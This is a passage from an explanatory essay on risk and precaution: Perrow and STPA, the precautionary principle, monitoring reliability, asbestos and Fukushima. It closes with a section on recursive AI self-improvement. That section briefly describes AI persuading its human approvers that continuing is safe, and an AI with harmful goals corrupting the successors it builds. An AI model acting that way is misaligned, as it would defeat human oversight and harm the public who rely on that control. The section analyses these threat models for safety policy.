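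Both sides chose cases that suited their argument. Perrow examined accidents. Critics such as the sociologist Andrew Hopkins have also complained that his two properties are too vague to measure, which makes the theory hard to test. The Berkeley group chose organisations with good records, so its work can't show how many others had similar habits and still had accidents. Carriers also have slack that a reactor lacks, because in peacetime they can usually stop flying. Their crews learn from thousands of landings, which helps little with an event that has never happened before.

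Scott Sagan, a political scientist, compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. No weapon had ever detonated by accident, which seemed to favour the Berkeley group, but Sagan found many close calls, some of which began with safety measures. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at a base in Minnesota saw a figure, probably a bear, climbing the fence and raised a sabotage alarm. Because of faulty wiring at an airfield in Wisconsin, the alarm there signalled nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped them on the runway after learning that there was no attack.

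Sagan concluded that the evidence favoured Perrow, although people did catch this error in time. The two theories conflict less than they seem to, because the Berkeley research makes a good case that organisations can have fewer accidents, while Perrow claims that they can't avoid them forever. Perrow's point matters more if a society could not recover from even one accident.

### Looking for unsafe actions

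Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed a method for finding the unexpected interactions that worried Perrow. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose software had to shut down the engines as soon as it landed. When the legs unfolded during the descent, their sensors falsely signalled contact, and the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. Every component did what its designers had specified. Engineers had expected the false signals but left them out of the software's requirements.

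System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) looks for commands that would be dangerous in a particular situation. It assumes the worst case and needs no failure probabilities. *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* uses the example of a computer that controls the doors of a train, and the analysis would go roughly like this:

1. Analysts decide which losses to prevent, here deaths and injuries, and which hazards could lead to them. The doors might open while the train is moving, close on a passenger, or stay shut in an emergency.
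2. They draw the control structure. The computer sends commands to the door motor, and sensors report the door's position and whether anything is in the way. The computer also receives information about the train's position and movement and about emergencies.
3. For each command, they look for situations in which it would be unsafe to give it, to leave it out, to mistime it, or to continue it for too short or too long a time.
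4. They work out how each unsafe command could occur, and how a safe command could fail to have its intended effect.

The third step might produce this table:

| How the command could be unsafe | Open doors | Close doors |
|---|---|---|
| Computer doesn't give it | Passengers need to escape from a stopped train | Train is about to leave |
| Computer gives it | Train is moving | Someone is in the doorway |
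| Wrong time | Before the train has fully stopped | After the train has started moving |
| Wrong duration | Ends before the gap is wide enough to escape through | Continues after the door meets a person |

Each entry becomes a rule, such as "the computer must never open the doors while the train is moving." In the fourth step, analysts look for ways it might do so anyway. Leveson and Thomas note that an aircraft's wheel-speed reading can briefly drop to zero during a skid, so the braking computer may register that the aircraft has stopped. A train could have the same problem if its wheels locked on wet rails. The sensor would correctly report that the wheels weren't turning, and the computer would open the doors while the train was still sliding. A second way of measuring speed would help.

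The train example also includes the case where the computer doesn't know whether the train is moving, so designers have to decide what it should do then. For hazards that people recognise late, analysts can similarly ask which actions would be unsafe if the hazard had already begun and nobody knew. In 2000, for example, they might have identified one such action as promoting rofecoxib to patients with heart disease while nobody could explain the heart attacks in the VIGOR trial. They could have identified it without knowing how large the risk was.

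Leveson and Thomas, who developed STPA, say that in every comparison it found all the accident scenarios that older methods found, and many more, at lower cost. They refer readers to workshop presentations for the evidence. Designers can use STPA to rank problems by the severity of the loss, but not by likelihood, because it doesn't produce probabilities. Analysts also have to name the loss at the start, and in 1930 nobody studying refrigerators would have listed damage to the ozone layer.

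### Preparing for what nobody predicted

Resilience is meant to help with dangers that no analysis has identified. In *Resilience Engineering in Practice* (2011), the Danish safety researcher Erik Hollnagel writes that a resilient organisation must be able to respond to disturbances, monitor what might soon affect it, learn from experience and anticipate changes further ahead. At Fukushima, TEPCO had anticipated the danger by calculating that a tsunami could reach 15 metres, but this didn't improve the plant's ability to respond. Operators had to improvise, using fire engines to pump water into the reactors. When no warning comes, monitoring can't help, and the outcome depends first on what people can do with the equipment and skills they already have.

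The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made a broader case for resilience in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasted it with anticipation, which meant predicting and preventing dangers. People can imagine far more dangers than will ever occur, and money spent on preventing the wrong ones cannot be spent on anything else. Wealth, knowledge and spare capacity help with almost any danger. He also argued that forbidding risky experiments can make people less safe, because they never discover the benefits.

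Suppose planners can list 100 equally harmful dangers, one of which will occur, and can afford to prevent ten. If they can't tell which is most likely, they have a 10% chance of preventing the one that would otherwise occur. Spending the same money on hospitals and emergency supplies would be better on average if it reduced the damage from any of the dangers by 30%, and it would also help with dangers that weren't on the list. Wildavsky accepted that anticipation works better when people know which danger is coming and how to prevent it.

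His argument assumes that people survive the first failure and learn from it. A 30% reduction in damage helps little if the remaining 70% is fatal. People may also fail to learn, as NASA did when it treated each damaged O-ring as evidence that the shuttle could tolerate damage.

Defenders of resilience can reply that people should take small, reversible steps, so that they can survive the first failure. A company can try a new process at one plant before building ten, and keep the old process ready. This is a strong reply when a harm affects people separately. By the rule of three, a trial large enough to expect three cases of a harm has a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Society can survive three cases of almost any illness, even if the patients die. Trials don't work for a harm that would destroy the whole system at once, because a trial large enough to reveal the harm would probably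 destroy the system.

Small steps also fail when the harm can grow by itself, because even a small step may then be impossible to reverse. In 1935 Australian sugar researchers imported about 100 cane toads to eat beetles that were damaging crops. The toads bred and spread, poisoning native predators, and nobody has been able to remove them.

Delay causes a similar problem if people keep expanding a process before its effects appear. Suppose 100 people start using a product, the number of users doubles every month and the harm takes a year to show. By the time the first users fall ill, about 400,000 people will be using it. To keep exposure small, the company would have to wait a year before the first doubling, even though nothing seemed wrong and its competitors were expanding. To know how long to wait, it would also need some idea of how long the harm takes to appear.

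## When is it justified to act before the evidence is conclusive?

A company takes a precaution when it delays a product for a year in case the product does harm that nobody can see yet. It accepts a definite loss to avoid a possible harm, and if all goes well it may never learn whether the delay was necessary. Governments make the same kind of choice about chemicals, power stations and epidemics. Many have agreed to follow a "precautionary principle", but its wording varies so much that two versions can lead to opposite decisions.

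### Weak and strong versions

Governments agreed on a weak version of the precautionary principle in Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Governments that face a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to delay cost-effective measures. Principle 15 doesn't specify which measures they should take.

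A group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists went further at a meeting in Wisconsin. Their *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) calls for precautions whenever an activity "raises threats of harm", even if scientists haven't fully established cause and effect. The harm doesn't have to be serious or irreversible, the precautions don't have to be cost-effective, and the burden of proof falls on whoever proposes the activity.

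The burden of proving safety is especially heavy for a hazard that people recognise late. Even a large drug trial in which every patient stays well can't rule out a rare harm. If the harm takes decades to appear, a company can't produce the evidence without exposing people for decades. A duty to prove safety therefore amounts to a ban unless regulators say how much evidence is enough.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, quotes a useful classification by Richard Stewart, another legal scholar. It lists four things the principle might mean when an activity carries an uncertain risk of substantial harm:

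| Version | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Non-preclusion | Regulators may act without scientific certainty |
| Margin of safety | Regulators keep the activity below the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm |
| Best available technology | Operators use the best technology, unless they can show there is no appreciable risk |
| Prohibition | Regulators ban the activity, unless its supporters can show there is no appreciable risk |

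Under Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Toxicologists create a margin of safety by dividing the doses observed in studies by uncertainty factors to set lower exposure limits. The Wingspread group called for precautionary measures even when cause and effect are not fully established, which could support requiring a particular technology or banning an activity.

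### Does the strong version forbid everything?

Sunstein accepts the weak version of the precautionary principle, which he considers a truism, though a useful one against people who demand certainty before spending money. He objects to a strong version that requires strict regulation of any plausible risk, whatever the cost. He argues that it forbids every option, including doing nothing, because regulation creates risks too. For example, banning nuclear power would probably lead to more coal burning. Strict testing keeps dangerous drugs off the market, but it also delays drugs that would save lives.

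American regulators proposed cutting the limit for arsenic in drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10, at a cost of more than $200 million a year. Estimates of the lives this would save ranged from five a year to over 100, which puts the cost per life between about $2 million and $40 million. The head of the EPA also warned that such costs had already forced some water companies to close, after which people dug wells containing even more arsenic. The strong version of the precautionary principle would require regulators both to adopt the stricter limit, because arsenic may kill people, and to reject it, because the wells may kill people.

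Sunstein thinks people overlook such conflicts because they consider one danger at a time. They mind losing what they have more than missing a benefit, and they worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. His argument works against a rule that officials apply mechanically to every risk. But it doesn't show that the risks on the two sides are equal, and one is often much larger than the other.

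The philosopher Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, builds a reply on the idea that precautions should be proportionate. Every application of the principle combines a degree of harm, a degree of evidence and a response. One version might ban any activity that could possibly do irreversible harm. Another might require a substitute, if one is feasible, when there is some scientific evidence of such harm. Steel proposes two tests for choosing among them:

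- **Consistency:** the version that justifies a precaution must not also recommend against that precaution because of its side effects.
- **Efficiency:** among the precautions that pass the consistency test, people should prefer the less costly.

An American dispute over bacon shows how this can work. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner recount in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that producers had long cured meat with nitrites, which prevent botulism, a rare but often fatal form of food poisoning. In the 1970s scientists found that nitrites can also form cancer-causing chemicals in the body. A rule to remove any additive that may cause a fatal disease would recommend banning nitrites. But the same rule would also recommend against the ban, because it could cause deaths from botulism, so the ban fails the consistency test.

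In 1978 the US Department of Agriculture instead told bacon producers to use less nitrite and to add vitamin C or a similar chemical to hinder the harmful reaction. The nitrite left in cured meat eventually fell across the industry to about a fifth of its earlier level, with no loss of protection against botulism. This precaution was justified because nobody had comparable evidence that it would kill anyone.

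Steel's tests are less decisive when people can plausibly predict a catastrophe both with and without the precaution. If a bare possibility counts as enough evidence, critics will find a possible catastrophe among the side effects of almost any precaution, and almost none will pass. If regulators demand good evidence, the principle is little help with hazards where such evidence comes late. Steel lets regulators adjust the standard of evidence to the case, which is sensible, but much of the decision then depends on how they adjust it.

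Sunstein suggests matching the response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence could justify research, stronger evidence a public warning, and still stronger evidence legal controls. This approach resembles having two alarm levels in monitoring, and it has the same weakness. If a process is developing quickly, the research may use up the time available to stop it.

### When nobody knows the probabilities

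Andy Stirling, who studies science policy at the University of Sussex, argues that officials often treat a problem as one of calculable risk when they lack the knowledge to calculate anything. He separates how much people know about probabilities from how much they know about the outcomes themselves:

| | Outcomes well defined | Outcomes disputed or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Good basis for probabilities** | Risk | Ambiguity |
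| **Poor basis for probabilities** | Uncertainty | Ignorance |

Road accidents are a matter of risk, because insurers have long records of them. A collapse of the Atlantic circulation is a matter of uncertainty, because scientists can describe it but cannot reliably estimate its probability. Ambiguity arises when people agree on what will probably happen but disagree about whether it is harmful. Some of the dispute over genetically modified crops involves ambiguity, because a crop that raises yields may also make farmers dependent on one seed company. The first manufacturers of CFCs were in a state of ignorance, because they did not know that the chemicals could damage the ozone layer.

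Stirling uses "risk" more narrowly than most safety engineers do, only for cases where probabilities are well founded. In those cases, people can weigh average costs and benefits. Under uncertainty, they can check whether a decision still looks right across a range of probabilities. Under ambiguity, more data won't settle the matter if people want different things. Under ignorance, the useful measures are those that don't depend on a forecast, such as watching for surprises, keeping several technologies in use and avoiding irreversible steps.

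Most real problems involve some ignorance of what could go wrong. The alternatives may also have dangers we don't know about, so the possibility of unknown dangers doesn't by itself favour stopping. That possibility counts most heavily against the option that would be hardest to undo.

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge explained why technologies are so often hard to undo. When a technology is new, it is easy to change, but people don't yet know its effects. By the time they do, factories, jobs and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. People who call for slower AI development often appeal to this dilemma. Collingridge didn't think better forecasting would solve it, and advised people to choose technologies whose faults they could discover quickly and correct cheaply.

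The dilemma is less severe when there are good alternatives to the hazardous technology. CFCs had been in use for about 40 years when scientists recognised the danger to the ozone layer, yet industrial countries ended almost all production by 1996, less than a decade after agreeing to limit it. A few companies made most of the CFCs and were able to develop substitutes. Fossil fuels have proved much harder to replace.

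### The value of keeping a choice open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits leaves out the value of flexibility. They were studying development that permanently destroys a natural environment.

Suppose a government can flood a valley to build a dam worth 50 units. There is a 40% chance that research over the next ten years will show the valley to be worth 100 units if left alone, and a 60% chance that it will turn out to be worth nothing special. Building now brings an average of

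50 − (0.4 × 100) = 10

Because 10 is more than zero, an analyst who compared only "build now" with "never build" would recommend the dam. But the government could also wait ten years and then build only if the valley proved ordinary. If the delay cost 10 units of the dam's value, waiting would bring

0.6 × (50 − 10) = 24

Waiting is better by 14 units. This gain comes entirely from being able to use the new information, and it exists even for a government that cares only about average outcomes. The gain disappears if the loss from delay exceeds about 33 units.

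The argument for waiting holds only if people learn something while they wait and building is harder to undo than waiting. The first condition is doubtful for a hazard that can only be recognised after it occurs. If nobody can study the danger except by running the process, then after ten years of waiting the government will have lost time and learned nothing. Waiting makes more sense if researchers can use the time to run small trials, do animal studies or develop better instruments.

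Precautions can be irreversible too. The economist Charles Kolstad pointed out in the 1990s that money spent on equipment to control greenhouse gases cannot be recovered if climate change turns out to be mild. A country that closes its nuclear plants may lose the trained staff it would need to reopen them. The value of keeping options open is therefore a reason to choose whichever course is easier to reverse, which is usually but not always the precaution.

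### How well must monitoring work?

People who want to continue a dangerous process often promise to monitor it and step in if something goes wrong. A short calculation shows how good the monitoring has to be. Let B be the benefit of continuing, p the chance of disaster without monitoring, L the loss from a disaster, and m the share of disasters that monitoring would avert. If stopping brings neither gain nor loss, then

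average result of continuing = B − p × L × (1 − m)

Suppose continuing brings 10 units, the chance of disaster is 1% and the loss is 10,000. Without monitoring, the average loss from disasters is 100 units, so continuing leaves people 90 units worse off. To break even, monitoring must reduce that average loss from 100 to 10, so it must avert at least 90% of disasters. In general,

m = 1 − B ÷ (p × L)

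The 90% covers every step from detection to effective action. If instruments detect 95% of onsets and people respond in time to 90% of those, monitoring averts only 85.5% of disasters.

It is difficult to prove that monitoring is reliable. To be 95% confident that it works at least nine times in ten, people would have to see it succeed 29 times in a row. Letting a real hazard develop that many times would be too dangerous, so they have to rely on drills and simulations, which include only the failures that somebody thought of.

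The required share changes with the inputs:

| Chance of disaster | Loss of 1,000 | Loss of 10,000 | Loss of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | no monitoring needed | no monitoring needed | 90% |
| 1% | no monitoring needed | 90% | 99% |
| 10% | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |

Each tenfold increase in the chance or size of the disaster means that monitoring can fail only a tenth as often.

Suppose four equally credible experts put the chance of disaster at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%. The average loss depends on the average probability, nearly 2.8%, which would require monitoring to avert 96% of disasters. The midpoint of the range in powers of ten, about 0.3%, would require it to avert only roughly 68%. Wide disagreement therefore raises the standard that monitoring must meet. Nine tenths of the average probability comes from the most pessimistic expert, so the decision depends almost entirely on whether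 that person deserves equal weight.

Errors in estimating the chance of disaster and the effectiveness of monitoring can also be connected, because a fast process may be both more likely to end in disaster and harder to catch. Suppose a disaster would cause a loss of 10,000 units, to be weighed against a benefit of 10. The process is equally likely to be slow, with a 0.2% chance of disaster and monitoring that averts 99% of disasters, or fast, with a 1.8% chance and monitoring that averts 81%. Using the averages of 1% and 90%, the expected loss is 10 units, equal to the benefit. The true expected loss is 17.2 units, because monitoring is less effective when disaster is more likely.

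Stopping may also be dangerous, as Sunstein would insist. If stopping carried a 0.1% chance of an equally large loss, its average result would be −10, and monitoring would need to avert only 80% of disasters to make continuing as good as stopping.

The Arrow and Fisher argument also applies to this example. Suppose the chance of disaster is either 0.01% or 1.99%, with equal probability, and a study could find out which. Without the study, the government should stop, because the average chance is still 1%. If the study found the lower chance, the government could continue, for a gain of 9 units, and if it found the higher one, the government could stop. The study is therefore worth up to 4.5 units for every period in which the process could run.

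These calculations become unreliable when the possible loss is enormous. If L is large enough, even a tiny probability is enough to rule out continuing, and someone can usually describe an equally improbable catastrophe that would follow from stopping. People then need a minimum standard of plausibility for deciding which scenarios to count, which brings back Steel's problem of where to set it.

### A century of warnings about asbestos

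Asbestos is the standard example of a hazard for which precautions came too late. Companies used the mineral in insulation, cement, brakes and textiles because it is cheap and resists fire.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1898 | Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reports that asbestos dust is injuring workers |
| 1906 | A London doctor, Montague Murray, tells a government committee about an asbestos worker who died of lung disease. A French inspector reports about 50 deaths at a textile factory |
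| 1930 | Edward Merewether and Charles Price find scarred lungs in about a quarter of the 363 British asbestos workers they examine |
| 1931 | Britain requires dust control in parts of the industry |
| 1955 | Richard Doll finds about ten times the normal rate of lung cancer among long-serving workers at a British factory |
| 1960 | Christopher Wagner and colleagues link asbestos in South Africa to mesothelioma, a rare cancer, including in people who had only lived near the mines |
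| 1985 | Britain bans blue and brown asbestos |
| 1999 | Britain bans white asbestos, and the European Union adopts a ban to take effect by 2005 |

Britain's full ban on asbestos came 101 years after Deane's report, but only part of that delay was a failure of precaution. In 1898 the evidence would have justified inexpensive measures such as ventilation and a medical survey of workers, but hardly a ban. After 1930 nobody could reasonably doubt that the dust scarred lungs, so weak dust control was neglect of a known hazard. The question of precaution arose again with each new disease. In the early 1960s, for instance, the link with mesothelioma was plausible but not yet firmly established.

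The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993. According to a Dutch estimate that the European Environment Agency cited in 2001, a ban in 1965 would have prevented about 34,000 of the nearly 53,000 deaths expected between 1969 and 2030, and saved some €19 billion in compensation and removal costs. Many of those deaths came long after the 1993 ban because people had already breathed in the fibres.

Even with asbestos, the alternatives mattered. The EPA tried to ban most asbestos products in the United States in 1989, but a federal court overturned most of the ban in 1991. Sunstein notes that the judges objected that some likely substitutes were known to cause cancer. The EPA didn't complete a ban on white asbestos until 2024.

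### How often are early warnings false?

The European Environment Agency's first volume of late lessons, published in 2001, covered 14 cases, including asbestos, radiation, overfishing and "mad cow" disease, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*. The agency drew twelve lessons, among them that governments should respond to ignorance as well as risk, monitor for the long term, examine alternatives and scrutinise a product's claimed benefits as well as its dangers. The agency's second volume, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), added cases such as leaded petrol and mercury poisoning.

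These histories show that governments can ignore good warnings for decades, but not how often warnings are good, because the agency chose the first volume's cases based on the harm that followed. Researchers who looked for rising variance only before known ecological collapses made the same mistake. The first volume's editors invited industry to submit examples of unnecessary precaution but received none they considered suitable.

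Hansen and Tickner tried to fill this gap for the second volume. They searched the literature, interviewed experts from industry, universities and campaign groups, and collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. They counted a case as a real false alarm only if a government had regulated the activity and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the suspected risk didn't exist. For that evidence, they looked first to international scientific panels, then to national bodies, and only then to individual studies.

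Of the 88 cases that critics had cited as needless regulation, four were confirmed as false alarms. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, and in another third the science was still unsettled. In the rest, governments had never regulated, the critics had considered only one of several dangers, or the question was how to trade one risk against another.

| False alarm | What the US government did |
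|---|---|
| Swine flu, 1976 | Set out to vaccinate the whole population against an epidemic that never came |
| Saccharin, 1977 | Required a cancer warning on the sweetener, which causes bladder cancer in rats but apparently not in people |
| Southern corn leaf blight, 1971 | Had farmers plant extra maize in case the disease ruined another harvest |
| Food irradiation | Withheld approval for about 20 years from a process that kills germs in food |

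Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed warnings. The figure of four in 88 doesn't establish this, because most of the cases came from a handful of books and websites by critics of regulation, who had picked them to make an argument. They aren't a random sample of precautions, and the agency's asbestos and mad cow cases aren't a random sample of warnings either. Tickner had also co-edited a book advocating the precautionary principle, though readers can check the classification against the published criteria.

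The definition is also strict. The measles vaccine scare doesn't count because no government restricted the vaccine, although worried British parents had fewer children vaccinated. Acid rain counts as a real risk because it damaged some sensitive mountain forests, even though most American forests weren't known to be affected. Rules against a real danger can still be excessive. Mobile phones were among the unsettled cases, but a 2024 review commissioned by the World Health Organization later found no link with brain cancer.

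Any such count will also miss false alarms, because when governments wrongly forbid something, nobody uses it and there may never be evidence that it was harmless. Wrongly allowing something is easier to detect, since people eventually fall ill and researchers can trace the cause. Hansen and Tickner do show that critics' favourite examples of needless precaution are mostly poor ones.

The swine flu case shows that a precaution can be reasonable and still prove unnecessary. In January 1976 twelve soldiers in New Jersey caught a new strain that resembled the virus of 1918, and one died. A new strain had never before appeared without causing a major epidemic. President Ford asked for $135 million to vaccinate everyone. Officials suspended the programme in December, after reports of 107 cases of a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal. By then about 40 million of the 200 million Americans had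 received the vaccine. Governments spent about $225 million, including the cost of lawsuits.

The flu epidemic of 1968 killed about 33,000 Americans and cost $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented half of a similar loss, the programme was worth its financial cost as long as the chance of an epidemic was above about 12%. Given the evidence in early 1976, it was reasonable to think the chance was that high.

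One adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. This would have kept the choice open, as Arrow and Fisher recommend. The head of the Center for Disease Control and a few colleagues rejected the idea because distributing the vaccine after an alarm would take too long. In 1957, health workers had given only about a quarter of the doses before large outbreaks began. The stronger criticism is that the full committee never discussed the option, and that officials continued when a British experiment and a study of monkeys suggested that the virus was mild.

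### When precaution does the harm

Swine flu vaccination killed a few people directly, but a precaution can also do harm that is much harder to see. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan shut down all its nuclear reactors within 14 months. Power companies replaced their output with imported fossil fuels, and electricity prices rose by about 10% in regions that had used little nuclear power and by up to 38% in regions that had relied on it.

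Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, used these regional differences to estimate how the higher prices affected health. They found that households used less electricity after a price rise, especially in winter, and that very cold weather then killed more people. This is plausible because most Japanese homes use electric air conditioners for heating. They estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014 in Japan's 21 largest cities, which have 28% of the population. If the effect was the same in the rest of the country, the total would be about 4,600.

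For comparison, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi cite a projection of 130 eventual deaths from the accident's radiation and a newspaper survey that attributed 1,232 deaths to the evacuation. They conclude that the shutdown probably caused more deaths than the accident. That conclusion depends on extending their estimate beyond the 21 cities, and the abstract of the journal version, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (2021), omits the comparison.

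It is also the wrong comparison for judging the shutdown, which could save lives only by preventing another accident. If the chance of another accident in those four years was 10%, that accident would have had to kill about 46,000 people for the shutdown to save lives on balance. This is far more than the Fukushima accident killed, even including deaths from the evacuation, which was itself a precaution.

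In 2011, however, nobody knew how many other plants had emergency equipment in basements that could flood. That was a good reason to close the most exposed plants while engineers inspected them, but a weaker reason to keep almost every reactor in the country shut for years. Two reactors at the Ohi plant ran from July 2012 to September 2013, but no others restarted until August 2015, when the first reactor reopened under new safety rules. The deaths came from people heating their homes less, so the government could probably have prevented some of them by helping households with their winter bills, even with every reactor shut.

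## Is self-improving AI a hazard of this kind?

AI companies already use AI systems to write code and run experiments for the next generation of AI. If better systems speed up this research, and faster research produces still better systems, progress could keep accelerating. People would have less and less time to test each system before the next one arrived, and they might not recognise that the process had started until it was well under way.

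### From Good's "intelligence explosion" to current usage

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpassed every person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) credits the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularising the term "recursive self-improvement" in the 2000s.

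Good's "unquestionably" was too strong, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. In chess, extra computing power brings smaller and smaller gains. A blog post from Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, argued in reply to Good that designing machines may be similar.

People now use the term for different things. Two researchers at METR (2026), an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, found that some writers apply it to any feedback from AI to AI research. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for AI that improves itself without people. In the broadest sense, the process has already begun. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask the narrower question of whether progress in AI would keep speeding up even if the number of researchers, the supply of computing power and other outside inputs stopped growing.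 They call such a speed-up self-sustaining acceleration.

### How much of the research AI does

AI can assist researchers, do most of the research, or run the whole process without human direction. As an assistant, it writes code or analyses data while people choose the questions and check the results. When AI does most of the research, it plans and runs whole projects, and people set priorities, approve major steps and help when it gets stuck. Without human direction, AI systems decide what to study, build their successor and pass the work on to it.

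No company has reported a self-improvement loop that runs without human direction. Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist who reviewed the companies' figures in September 2026, notes that Anthropic's models collaborate on or lead more than 90% of its research tasks but haven't completed any autonomously. At OpenAI, models needed human help with 14% of research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes.

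If AI did all the research, progress wouldn't necessarily accelerate, and could even slow each year if ideas became hard enough to find. Progress could also speed up a great deal while people were still involved.

People may lose control of the process while they are still approving each step. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026) considers a loop in which AI does everything except approve its own next steps. The people approving them might stop understanding what is happening and let the process continue because the AI argues that it is safe. Conitzer compares them to a judge deciding on bail after an opaque computer program has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges tend to defer to a simple program, people will find it even harder to overrule an AI that knows far more than they do.

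### Why a fast loop could be dangerous

Some of the work that makes AI safe is hard to speed up. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord warns that AI capabilities could outpace safety research, decisions within companies and society's ability to respond. If AI research went ten times as fast, AI would advance as much during a three-month safety test as it now does in two and a half years.

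Each new system would also be a bigger jump from the last, so society would have less chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful ones. An AI with harmful goals could deliberately corrupt the successors it helped to build. A company a few months ahead of its rivals might gain an overwhelming lead. Ord points out that many of these dangers would arise even if progress became ten times faster and then stayed at that pace.

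Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe the problem as a gap between what AI can do and what people can control. They write the gap as a subtraction but acknowledge that neither quantity has an agreed measure, so nobody can yet set a limit on the gap the way an engineer sets a trip point for pressure.

### A model of the feedback

Economists often analyse self-improvement with a model of innovation that Charles Jones published in 1995. Ord explains how it applies to AI. Let A be the capability of AI, measured by how much research work its software gets from a given amount of computing power. If AI does all the research, then

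research effort = computing power × A

What this effort achieves depends on two numbers. The return to research effort, a, is usually below 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The other number, b, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as A rises. With constant computing power, the model gives

growth rate of A = constant × A^(a − b)

If a is 0.6, doubling A also doubles research effort, which by itself would make growth 52% faster (2^0.6 = 1.52). But ideas have also become harder to find. If b is 0.5, this divides the growth rate by 1.41, leaving it 7% higher than before. If b is 0.75, it divides the growth rate by 1.68, leaving it 10% lower. Progress accelerates when a/b is above 1 and slows when it is below 1.

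The model therefore has an exact threshold, but a company could have trouble telling which side of it it was on. Suppose that capability is tripling every year when AI takes over the research:

| Years since AI took over | Capability if growth speeds up (b = 0.5) | Capability if growth slows down (b = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 times | 2.8 times |
| 2 | 12 times | 6.7 times |
| 3 | 55 times | 15 times |
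| 5 | about 2,900 times | 55 times |

After a year, the two cases differ by only 16%. Estimates of how fast AI software is improving now differ by much more than that. Cunningham and colleagues cite one that its efficiency grows 3.5 times a year and another that it grows 10 times. By the third year the difference between the two cases would be hard to miss, but in the accelerating case AI would already be 55 times as capable as at the start. The early difference would be even smaller if people were still doing much of the research, because the feedback would be weaker.

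Taken literally, the accelerating case reaches infinite capability after about nine years. Ord shows that this could happen only if the time for each round of improvement shrank towards zero. If every round takes at least a week, for example, at most 52 fit in a year, and each adds a finite amount of capability. Ord thinks a plausible explosion would speed up until the rounds were as short as possible, continue at a fast but steady rate and finally level off. Companies could track how long their rounds take, and Ord suggests that regulators might require them to report it.

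### How strong is the loop now?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI systems. A difference of one point separates two successive Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. The loop sustains itself if

return to research × extra research effort per point × index points from better software > 1

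The return to research is a/b from the earlier model. Cunningham and colleagues put it at 1, because the efficiency of AI software and the effort spent on research have both roughly tripled each year. From data on past models, they estimate the effect of better software on the index at 6.5, so doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. Each point must therefore raise research effort by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

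They estimate that the actual increase is at most about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than the model Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. In a survey published in April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to 9% per point. At that rate, doubling the software's efficiency raises research effort by just under half, compared with a doubling of effort in the earlier model, where AI does all the research.

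Cunningham and colleagues say the fourfold gain is probably an overestimate, and a twofold gain would mean only 4% per point. But the 15% requirement is uncertain too. If software efficiency is growing tenfold a year rather than threefold, the same formula lowers the requirement to about 7%, and a 9% gain would already be enough to sustain the loop. The requirement rises if research effort has been growing faster than they assumed. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for AI coding grew 100-fold in six months, which suggests that it has. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the gain per point to increase as AI gets better at research.

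Naam is more sceptical and estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The figures of 9% and 15% imply that it would need to be less than twice as strong. Naam's case relies partly on OpenAI's records, in which models reached an 80% success rate only on research tasks that take a person about 15 minutes. That task length hardly changed over the first seven months of 2026. The models may still have been getting better, because researchers may have given them harder tasks as the models improved. But the records do suggest that coding tests, on which models can handle tasks lasting hours, exaggerate how well they do research.

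Experiments may also limit the pace, because researchers still have to train models to test their ideas. Suppose thinking and experiments each take half of a project's time. If AI makes the thinking ten times faster, the project still takes 55% as long as before, and even instant thinking would only double the pace. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. This limit isn't fixed, since better AI could choose more informative experiments and its sales could pay for more computing power. A study of how far research labour can replace computing power was inconclusive.

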